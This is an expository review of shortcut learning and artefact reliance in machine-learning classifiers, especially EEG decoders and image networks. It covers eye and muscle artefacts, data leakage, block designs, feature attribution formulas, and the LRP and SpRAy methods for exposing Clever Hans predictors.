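# Detecting shortcut learning and artefact reliance with feature attributions and sanity checks

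## Shortcuts, artefacts and feature attributions: the background

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on an incidental pattern in its training data instead of the signal its builders wanted it to use. Researchers often look for it with feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output, but they disagree about how much they can conclude from these scores.

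A recent example comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell from four seconds of EEG whether a person was closing, or imagining closing, the left or the right fist. They started from LaBraM, a network already trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG, and tested it on people whose recordings it had not seen. The brain areas that control the hands lie towards the top and sides of the head, but in many of the trained models the attributions were concentrated on the forehead, at the electrodes nearest the eyes. This may be because the target that told participants which fist to close appeared on the matching side of the screen, so they probably glanced left on left-fist trials and right on right-fist trials.

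These forehead-reading models scored close to 50% on new people, about what guessing gives, although they had fitted their training data. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a rule from the eye signal that did not generalise. This does not fully account for the result, because the people in the test set saw the same targets on the same sides, so a rule based on glances might have worked for them too. Two of the five fully retrained models passed 70%, with attributions at the temples and the sides of the forehead, but the team suspected activity related to eye movement there too. In a follow-up, they trained 20 new models without ten electrodes from that region. Median balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 53.0%, against 73.6% for 20 models with every electrode. Those electrodes evidently carry useful information, but the drop does not show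 whether it comes from the eyes, the face or the brain.

In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault when they re-examined a study that had reported 94% accuracy in telling from EEG which of ten characters a person was writing. Participants had written "HELLO, WORLD!" on a tablet with each character in its own box, and they had looked at the tablet as they wrote, so the direction of their gaze revealed the character. Ravishankar and colleagues reached 85.6% accuracy using only one component of the signal, which represents horizontal eye movement. The decoder also failed to generalise between instances of the letter L in different boxes.

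### Shortcuts and artefacts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails in the conditions where people want to use the model. An artefact is a part of the input that does not come from the thing being studied, such as an eye blink in an EEG recording or a watermark on a photograph.

Shortcuts and artefacts often occur together, as in the handwriting study, but they need not. Ravishankar and colleagues describe another handwriting experiment in which the letter appeared on the screen at the moment the participant began to write it. A decoder could have picked up the brain's visual response to the letter. That response is brain activity, not an artefact, but it would be useless to a paralysed person who wants to write a letter that isn't on a screen. Ravishankar and colleagues also point to experiments that recorded all the trials of one letter in a single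 block. EEG drifts over a session, so a decoder can work out when a trial took place and therefore which letter was written. An artefact can also occur without offering a shortcut, as when blinks are equally common in every class.

Many papers call this behaviour the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) applies the name to models that appear to perform a complex task while exploiting an unintended signal in the data.

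### What an EEG recording contains

EEG laboratories place electrodes by a common scheme, the 10–20 system, which spaces them at 10% or 20% of the distance between landmarks on the skull. *Quantitative electroencephalography as a next-generation tool in neurodiagnostics* (Kopańska, Trojniak and Pachalska, 2026) describes denser versions with 74 and about 345 positions. The letters in an electrode's name give its region. Fp (frontal pole) and AF electrodes sit on the forehead, F behind them, C across the middle of the head, T at the temples, P further back and O at the back. Odd numbers mark the left side, even numbers the right, and z the midline, so Iz is the midline electrode at the base of the skull. C3 and C4 matter most for hand movement because they lie over the left and right motor cortex, each of which controls the opposite hand. *A large electroencephalographic motor imagery dataset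 for electroencephalographic brain computer interfaces* describes the contrast between the two electrodes as a standard basis for telling imagined left-hand movements from imagined right-hand ones.

Currents from each source in the brain weaken and blur as they spread through the fluid, skull and scalp, a process called volume conduction. One source therefore reaches many electrodes, and each electrode picks up a mixture of many sources. According to *Analysis of Relation between Brainwave Activity and Reaction Time of Short-Haul Pilots*, sources within 3 cm of an electrode account for only part of what it measures.

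The mixture includes a good deal that is not brain activity. Puce and Hämäläinen (2017), in *A Review of Issues Related to Data Acquisition and Analysis*, warn that signals from the body can be several orders of magnitude larger than the brain signals of interest, although they tend to have a characteristic place on the scalp:

- **Eyes.** Blinks and eye movements appear at the front and front sides of the head. In the recordings behind *Measuring motor intent for BCI control*, blinks stood out as large transients at Fp1 and Fp2. Most of their power is below 5 Hz, by the criteria that *Gamma Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation Enhances Working Memory Ability in Healthy People* gives for cleaning EEG.
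- **Muscles.** The same criteria place muscle activity near the temples, at 20 Hz and above. Puce and Hämäläinen add that activity in the face and neck can reach down into the alpha band, around 8 to 12 Hz, which researchers also use to detect imagined movement.
- **Heart.** The heartbeat is strongest at low electrodes towards the back, and especially where a cap extends down the left side of the neck.
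- **Mains electricity.** Nearby equipment adds a hum at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues tested their attribution method on a task with a known answer. They trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats from the EEG, and in every run the attributions concentrated at Iz, the electrode closest to the heart in that set-up.

A decoder can learn to rely on an artefact that varies with the label. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, ran data from seven experiments with 40 participants through 2,592 cleaning pipelines. Removing muscle artefacts lowered accuracy most clearly when the decoder had to tell left-hand from right-hand button presses, where each hand produces its own muscle activity. Removing eye artefacts lowered accuracy most clearly when the decoder had to tell which side a visual target had appeared on.

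Cues on a screen can create the same problem in studies of imagined movement. *Review of the BCI Competition IV* describes a widely used dataset in which participants imagined moving the left hand, right hand, foot or tongue when an arrow pointed left, right, down or up, respectively. An exploratory analysis in *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025) found large deflections in the eye-movement channels, particularly for the tongue and feet, the two classes with vertical arrows.

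### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns $d$ scores, one for each feature's contribution to the output $f(x)$. The features are usually pixels in a photograph, while in EEG each feature is the voltage at one electrode at one moment. An attribution map shows the scores in the layout of the input, for one input or averaged over many. EEG researchers often also sum the scores over time, which leaves one value per electrode to draw on an outline of the head.

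The model's output is a single number, which can be divided among $d$ features in infinitely many ways. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the problem has no unique solution without further requirements. The common methods add different requirements. Below, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $f$ is the model's score for the class in question.

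The **gradient** measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes very slightly:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

**Gradient times input** multiplies this slope by the feature's actual value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

**Integrated gradients** compares the input with a baseline $x'$, for instance an all-zero input, and averages the slope along the straight line between them:

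$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

**Occlusion** replaces one feature (or one patch of features) with a baseline value and records the change in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), the method in the fist study, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. With $x_i$ as the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ as the weight between the two, the epsilon rule is

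$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. At the input layer, the relevances $R_i$ are the attributions.

**SHAP** scores a feature by adding it to each combination of the other features and averaging the resulting changes in the model's output. This requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent.

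Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016) introduced LRP to EEG in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*, using the rule above without the $\epsilon$ term. They read positive relevance as evidence for the class the network had chosen and negative relevance as evidence against it. In trials classified correctly and confidently, relevance was concentrated in small regions that made sense for hand movement. In wrong or uncertain trials, some of it moved to the front and back of the head, which they thought might indicate eye movements and visual activity. The sign of the relevance is not always this easy to interpret. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained the same network several times on one task and got maps that were nearly identical except that the signs were swapped, so they used only the size of the scores.

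A model with two features is enough to show how far the choice of method matters. Let

$$f = 2a + 0.5b, \qquad a = 1,\; b = 4$$

so that the output is 4. The gradient is 2 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, which puts $a$ four times above $b$. Gradient times input gives $1 \times 2 = 2$ for $a$ and $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ for $b$, a tie. Neither calculation contains an error. The gradient is about what a small nudge to each feature would do, while the product is about how the present output of 4 divides between them.

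With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and occlusion also give 2 and 2, and so does LRP when $\epsilon$ is negligible. But if the average value of $b$ is 4 and an analyst uses that average as the baseline for $b$, integrated gradients and occlusion both give $b$ a score of zero, even though the model and the input are the same.

In large networks, the differences between attribution methods are less simple, although some methods give the same result under particular conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that LRP with the epsilon rule matches gradient times input in networks that use the ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero) and have no bias terms. They also report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below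 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should state the ones they made.

### Sensitivity, association and reliance

When an attribution map highlights an artefact, saying that the model "uses" it can mean three separate claims. Much of the later disagreement comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A model is sensitive to a feature if its output changes when the feature changes. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues tested their best fist classifier for sensitivity by overwriting electrodes with an average signal, starting with those that had the highest LRP scores for the trial. Over ten steps, this changed the output about 15 times as much as overwriting electrodes in random order, so the classifier was sensitive to the electrodes with high LRP scores. The test did not measure whether the classifier became less accurate.

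Association means that the feature carries statistical information about the label in the data, whether or not a particular model uses it. In the handwriting study, for example, the eye-movement component alone predicted the character 85.6% of the time. In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) state that if a classifier beats chance on brain recordings, the recordings contain some information that distinguishes the conditions. Above-chance accuracy does not establish where that information comes from.

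A model relies on a feature if its accuracy depends on the feature's association with the label, and so falls when that association is removed. A study by Bibián and colleagues comes close to showing this. They used slow EEG signals to decode which of four directions participants reached in. Decoding worked when participants could move their eyes and heads freely, but accuracy fell to about chance when they were told to keep both still.

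That account of the study comes from a critique, *Comment on "On the Extraction of Purely Motor EEG Neural Correlates"* (2022), by Ofner, Pereira and colleagues, whose earlier work Bibián and colleagues had questioned. The critics accept the result but doubt that it shows an absence of usable brain signal. The analysis had only 50 trials per class for 100 features, and its time window started at least two seconds after the cue that gave the direction, by which time the relevant brain activity might have faded. Their objection concerns why decoding failed once people kept still, and it does not challenge the evidence that eye and head movements had supported the accuracy before.

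The attribution formulas above take in a model and an input but not the label, so they most directly describe some form of sensitivity. A claim about association or reliance needs further evidence, because the three do not always occur together. A model can be sensitive to a feature that has no association with the label, such as a suppressor, which helps the model cancel noise in another feature. An artefact can predict the label well in a dataset but have no effect on a given model's output. A model can also be sensitive to an artefact that predicts the label but lose no accuracy when that association is removed, because its other features are enough to keep its decisions correct. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a paper on networks that clean EEG, makes the related point that highlighting an influential region does not establish that the attribution drives the network's behaviour.

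Researchers differ on how to detect shortcuts. Some read attribution maps directly and treat attributions concentrated in an implausible place, such as the forehead in a hand-movement task, as a sign of a shortcut. Others want the attribution method to pass tests first, such as checking that its maps change when random weights replace the trained ones. Critics of weight maps object that a model can put heavy weight on a feature unrelated to the label, so a highlighted artefact may not be a shortcut. Still others prefer to remove the suspected artefact from the signal, or break its link with the label, and measure how accuracy changes.

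## Why high validation accuracy can hide a shortcut

Developers usually divide one collection of recordings or photographs into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a test set for measuring the final model's accuracy. All three sets then come from the same equipment and procedure, and often from the same people. If an artefact appears with a label in the training set, it appears with that label about as often in the other two, so a model that uses the artefact gets those examples right as well.

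### A worked example with blinks

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of "left" and "right" trials, and that people blink in 90% of the left trials and 10% of the right ones. One candidate model looks only for blinks. It answers "left" when it finds one and "right" when it doesn't, so its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{blink}\mid\text{left}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - P(\text{blink}\mid\text{right})\big)$$

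On validation data with the same blink rates, the candidate that relies on blinks has an accuracy of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9, or 90%. Another candidate uses the brain's motor signal and is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person blinks.

| Data | Blinks in left trials | Blinks in right trials | Blink-only model | Brain-signal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (same link as in training) | 90% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
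| Blinks balanced across classes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Link reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 75% |

Anyone who chooses by validation accuracy will choose the blink-only model, even with a larger validation set. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 trials reduces the standard error of the 90% figure from about one percentage point to about a tenth of a point, but the figure is still measured on data in which blinks reveal the label.

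Giving one model both signals does not solve the problem either. A blink favours "left" by odds of 9 to 1, while a brain signal that is right 75% of the time favours its answer by only 3 to 1. If the two are independent within each class and disagree, the odds still favour the blink by 3 to 1, so the most accurate rule on these data is always to follow the blink. Real brain signals vary in strength, and an unusually clear one could outweigh a blink, but training still puts little pressure on the model to learn the brain signal well.

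The blink-only model's accuracy falls only when the link between blinks and labels weakens, and that link still holds in the validation data. In published studies, such links have come from leakage between training and test data, from the order in which experimenters presented the classes, and from confounds present in every recording. A data split that exposes one of these faults can miss the others.

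### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training. EEG studies are prone to it because researchers often cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. If they assign the segments to training and test sets at random, the same people end up in both. Segments from the same person resemble each other more than they resemble other people's segments, so a network can learn to recognise each person and attach the right diagnosis.

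Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much this matters by testing two published network designs, unchanged, with two kinds of split. One assigned segments at random, and the other kept all of a person's segments on the same side.

The first network was trained to detect Alzheimer's disease using data from 49 patients with dementia due to Alzheimer's and 49 people who had complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. The team cut each person's five-minute, eyes-open recording into two-second segments. Accuracy was 99.8% when the team split the data by segment and 53.0% when they split it by person. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure, 43.1% to 64.8%, includes 50%, so the network may have done no better than chance.

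The other network had to tell seizures from normal activity in recordings of 14 people with epilepsy, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. A smaller drop is expected here because every patient contributed both kinds of segment, so recognising the patient did not reveal the label. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned a different seizure pattern for each patient.

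They also surveyed 63 studies that used deep learning on EEG to identify psychiatric or neurological conditions. Only 17 clearly used different people for training and testing in every analysis. Another 39 split the data by segment, three used both methods, and four did not give enough detail. These counts may overstate the problem a little. The team put a study in the segment group if it described cutting up recordings but didn't mention separating people. Some of those researchers may have separated people without saying so. The group also includes studies that trained a separate model for each patient. Testing on the same patient is reasonable if the device will be calibrated to each user, although that requires labelled recordings from every user.

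Training and test sets can share stimuli as well as people. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which ten people each saw 72 pictures from six categories, with every picture repeated 72 times. Of 19 papers that had used it to decode the category, 18 appeared to train and test on responses to the same pictures. A decoder could therefore learn to recognise the response to a particular picture without learning anything about its category.

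The team measured the effect by testing each trained model on new responses to pictures from the training set and on responses to pictures outside that set. They estimate that the usual method overstated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%. They also sorted the pictures into made-up categories whose members had nothing in common, and the models could "decode" those too.

The overestimate rose by 0.26% for each extra 1% of accuracy under the faulty method, so the models that looked best had gained the most from the fault. This is the selection problem from the blink example, now in real data. Kilgallen and colleagues found that the improvements six later papers had reported over the original study appeared to vanish when the models were tested on new pictures.

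### Block designs

The order in which an experiment shows its pictures can also create a shortcut. *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (Spampinato et al., 2017) reported 82.9% accuracy in telling from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people each saw 50 pictures of every kind, for half a second each, and all 50 pictures of a kind were shown consecutively in a single block. The test pictures were different from the training pictures but came from the same blocks.

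In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) argued that the decoder was identifying each block from the slow drift of the EEG, regardless of what was on the screen. When they reanalysed the original data, a standard linear classifier reached 94.0% accuracy. The original type of network still reached 92.9% when they gave it only one millisecond of signal from a random moment in each trial. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a decoder that relied on that response should have needed more than a single random sample.

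They then recorded new data from one person using the same pictures. With the pictures in blocks, the linear classifier scored 100% and the original type of network scored 63.1%. With the pictures in random order, known as a rapid-event design, all five classifiers scored between 0.7% and 2.7%. The published version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, extended the recordings to six people and found the same pattern.

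One of their checks resembles the blink example in reverse. In the random-order recordings, they replaced each trial's true label with its block number, so the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures. Accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100% for several classifiers. A decoder can evidently do very well on such recordings without any information about what the person saw.

The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that drift had inflated their result, because they had mistakenly used unfiltered signals. With the slow activity filtered out, their best network still reached 48.8% accuracy using only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz. They also tested whether drift could explain the remaining accuracy. Participants had looked at a blank screen for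 ten seconds between blocks, and a network that was recognising the period of the recording should have assigned these blank stretches to the block before or after. The networks did so in 3.8% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the network and the frequencies, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

Palazzo and colleagues attributed the critics' results to poor recording conditions. Their own sessions lasted a few minutes with rests in between, while the critics' lasted more than 23 minutes without a reported break. People who stopped paying attention during such long sessions would respond weakly to the pictures, leaving drift as the main signal. The critics also trained a separate model for each person, which makes it easier for a model to exploit that person's drift.

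These are fair objections to the critics' estimate of the effect's size, but they do not establish that the remaining 49% comes from seeing the pictures. The test trials behind that figure still came from the same blocks as the training trials. Frequencies above 55 Hz also include muscle activity, and muscle tension could differ between blocks. The blank-screen test is weaker than it looks, because a network trained on responses to pictures may not recognise the same drift when the screen is blank. When Palazzo and colleagues showed the pictures in random order in their own experiment, their networks scored between 2.1% and 3.0%. They attribute this to the random order, which they think suppresses the brain's response.

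*Confounds in the Data*, a further reply by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, tested the newer networks, including the one that produced the 48.8% result. On filtered random-order recordings from six people, every classifier scored between 1.7% and 3.6%. Filtering had not removed the block effect either. When the labels were block numbers, one network still scored between 19% and 84% on filtered data, depending on the person.

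They also found that separating the blocks isn't always enough. Some participants did the whole block experiment twice, with the classes in the same order both times. A model trained on one run and tested on the other, without filtering, scored as high as 42% for one person. Another participant had a run with the classes in a different order, and a model trained on one order and tested on the other scored close to chance. The EEG apparently changes in a similar way during each session, so when the class order is repeated, the time since the start can reveal the class.

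In *Rebuttal to 'Comments on "Decoding Brain Representations…"'*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) reject a later evaluation in which some other methods beat chance and theirs did not, because they consider its procedure unfair. Both sides accept that the original 83% was too high. It is harder to settle whether EEG recorded this way holds any usable information about the 40 classes, because a null result may only mean that there were too few trials. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues note in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* that the failed attempt with random order used datasets no larger than the original.

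Block designs are common enough for this to matter beyond one dataset. Li and colleagues checked 122 other papers on EEG classification. About a third seemed free of the problem, about a third seemed to have it, and the rest had too little detail to tell. In about a dozen cases, the data came from a carefully designed experiment, but later users introduced the fault by splitting the data differently.

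A decoder's errors can reveal a block effect. In a handwriting dataset with one block per letter, Ravishankar and colleagues noticed that the decoder tended to confuse neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, whether or not people write them with similar movements. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, those neighbours were also close together in time.

### Confounds present in every recording

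Splitting the data by person and block does not help when the artefact goes with the label for everyone. The Alzheimer's data from the leakage study may contain such an artefact, because the patients were 73.9 years old on average and the comparison group 63.9. The network failed to tell the two groups apart in new people, but a better one might have succeeded by picking up signs of age, which would have raised validation accuracy even with a split by person.

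Chest radiographs provide a well-documented case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on a dataset whose images with COVID-19 came from one source and whose images without it came from another. Many groups were using datasets like this early in the pandemic. The networks were scored by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks scored above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

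The two sources differed in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the lettered markers radiographers place in the image to show the patient's left or right side. Images of new patients from the same source would have the same kind of marker, so splitting the data by patient would not remove the shortcut.

In EEG, the experimental procedure can have this effect because every participant sees the same cues and gets the same instructions, as with the left and right targets in the fist study. Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-D3*, call the result "hidden overfitting", since splitting the data correctly by person does not remove it. They trained two widely used networks, EEGNet and EEGConformer, to tell whether someone was moving, with examples of rest taken from the moments before each trial. They tested the networks on people whose data was not used in training.

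One of the datasets also had control trials, in which participants saw the same display but kept still. If the networks had learned to detect movement, they should have classified these trials as rest. When the team used them in place of the pre-trial moments, the two networks lost 18% and 16% accuracy at the start of the movement, and 16% and 17% just after it. This is probably partly because the display evokes its own brain response at the start of a trial, and people hold back their blinks until the trial ends. Both make a trial look different from the period before it, even if nobody moves.

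As a remedy, Ludwig and colleagues trained a network to separate the EEG into components, kept two that looked like motor activity, and built a very small classifier on those. On the control trials, its accuracy rose by 3% at the start of the movement and fell by 2% after it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their method, because they identified the motor components partly by how each one behaved on those same control trials. This bias doesn't affect the accuracy losses they measured in the two standard networks.

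Cleaning the data first is an alternative, but according to Ludwig and colleagues, most deep-learning papers on EEG decoding do not apply artefact removal or do not mention it. The review they cite dates from 2019, so it does not measure current practice. Cleaning can also fail without anyone noticing. The team filtered out everything below 8 Hz and above 40 Hz, after which blinks were no longer visible. They then trained a small network to undo the filter, and it recovered most of the blinks, even in people it had not trained on. A decoder could in principle do the same. Artefact removal also will not remove the brain's response to the cue, because that response is not an artefact.

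### What each kind of split can expose

| Test data | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random segments from the training recordings | Memorising of single segments | Recognition of people, stimuli or blocks; confounds shared by everyone |
| New people | Recognition of people | Repeated stimuli; cues, eye movements or age differences that go with the label for everyone |
| New stimuli | Memory of particular stimuli | Recognition of people or blocks |
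| New blocks with the classes in a different order | Drift and time since the start of the session | Cues and movements that go with the label in every block |
| A new site, or a control condition | A shared confound, if its link to the label is weaker or absent there | Any confound that the new data share |

Splitting by person can also expose a block effect, because drift can differ between people. When Li and colleagues trained on five of the original six participants and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about 3%. This drop alone would be weak evidence of a shortcut, because brain signals differ so much between people that a decoder using real responses to the pictures might also have failed on a new person. The random-order recordings are better evidence because their training and test trials came from the same person.

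Tests at a new site are ambiguous in the same way. Another hospital may have different scanners and sicker patients as well as different markers, and any of these could lower a model's score. Comparing accuracy on the two datasets can reveal that the model depends on something that changed between them, but not which change mattered.

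## The case for reading attribution maps

Many developers have no second site where they could test a model, and a drop in accuracy there would not show what caused it. Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and colleagues argue that attribution maps can provide this missing information. The maps show which parts of an input a model used to reach its decision, which accuracy does not measure.

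Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues give the best-known statement of this view in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). They accept that testing could in theory expose any faulty rule. But this would take test data covering every way the input can vary, and real test sets are often small and unrepresentative. A map requires no new data, and its reader doesn't have to guess the artefact beforehand. It also describes a single decision, which matters because a network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its wheelhouse. Ranking features across the whole dataset would hide this difference.

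### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

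The Fisher vector classifier and the network performed almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision is high when the images that a model ranks as most likely to show a horse do show one. In the LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, but for some images most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had such a tag. These photographs came from the same horse-themed website, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

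The team then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

The map only suggested what to edit. The editing was an intervention, and it showed that the classifier was sensitive to the tag because the classifier's answers changed.

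A few edited images cannot show how much of the classifier's accuracy depended on the tag. In a broader comparison, the Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. But photographs from one website may be alike in other ways. Other researchers later re-tested the watermark case under controlled conditions.

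The tag also cannot account for most of the 80.45%, because four-fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. Many of the others came from show-jumping events, and the maps indicated that the classifier was using the hurdles. For boats, the maps similarly showed positive relevance for the water and negative relevance for boats that blocked the view of it. The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

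Lapuschkin and colleagues think the Fisher vector classifier's design is partly responsible. It divides the image into regions and summarises each one separately, so it can easily pick up a tag that is always in the same corner. The network, by contrast, had already learned from ImageNet what horses and zebras look like.

Researchers have also used attribution maps to study networks that play video games. One network played Atari Pinball better than human players, but its maps showed no relevance on the flippers. Replays showed that it scored by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over the same switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn, so this strategy is a shortcut, although it involves no artefact.

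### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and nobody can read thousands of them with equal care. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few from each. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size by adding up the relevance within each cell of a coarse grid. The team used 20 × 20 cells, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
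3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the few maps most like it. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and look for a gap between small and large ones. The number of eigenvalues before the gap suggests how many groups there are.
5. Assign the maps to that many clusters.
6. Look at examples from each cluster, alongside the original images, and decide what the model was responding to.

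The fourth step works as follows. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. Let $W$ be the matrix of these values, and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

Suppose there are six maps in two groups of three, and each map is linked only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Adding a single link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The graph is now connected, so only one eigenvalue is exactly zero, but the second is small and the gap after it still suggests two groups. Clusters of real maps usually have some links between them, so analysts look for a gap instead of counting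 zeros. SpRAy uses a normalised version of $L$, which lets analysts compare classes with different numbers of images.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The team identified four strategies: relying on a horse and rider, on hurdles, on the tag in upright photographs, and on the tag in wide ones. The neural network's horse maps formed a single connected group, as did the photographs.

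Clustering the photographs themselves would not have exposed the tag. The tag covers few pixels, so two tagged photographs can otherwise look quite different, and the algorithm would group them by colour and composition. In the attribution maps of tagged photographs, most of the relevance lies on the tag, so these maps resemble each other.

Clustering can also find strategies that people miss when they look at single maps, because a pattern that is easy to dismiss in one map is harder to ignore when it recurs in the same place in many. The team had noticed no problem with aeroplanes when they looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes. SpRAy then isolated a small group of aeroplane maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs,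 this mostly produced strips of plain blue.

They again checked with an intervention, padding the images in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, padding in a suitable plain colour raised the score, and it did so more at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected from the maps. Most of the relevance in this class still fell on the aeroplane, however, so the padding was not the network's main evidence.

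### Artefacts in large image datasets

ImageNet's standard classification set has 1,000 classes, too many to compare their eigenvalues by hand. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, automated the comparison with a score for how cleanly a class's maps separate into clusters. The score compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, averaged over several ways of clustering. They applied it to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and inspected the classes that looked promising.

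| ImageNet class | What the maps in a distinct cluster highlighted |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre of the image |
| Stole | The heads of mannequins wearing the stole |
| Laptop | The same lid, drawn from the same angle with different pictures on it |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

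Anders and colleagues also studied two datasets with known problems. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, coloured plasters appear beside only one class of lesion, a benign type of mole. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a benign mole could miss a cancer. In Adience, a collection of faces, shirt collars are common among the men and rare among the women, and a network trained to classify gender used collars as evidence for "male". Test accuracy was 82.15% for the ISIC network and 94.02% for the Adience network.

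To test whether the separability score predicted artefacts, the team inspected the 20 highest-scoring ImageNet classes, the 20 lowest and 63 others chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score strongly indicated an artefact. Among the rest, the score was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts. The most distinct cluster within a class is also not always the suspicious one. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of the trunks, and the upper-body cluster came third.

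SpRAy missed some artefacts in a test where the team had planted them. The team made ten versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit in each, and trained a network on each version. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured examples from the plain ones for six of the ten digits. It did not reveal the colour artefact for the digit 8, although that network had a fairly strong tendency to label other coloured digits as 8s.

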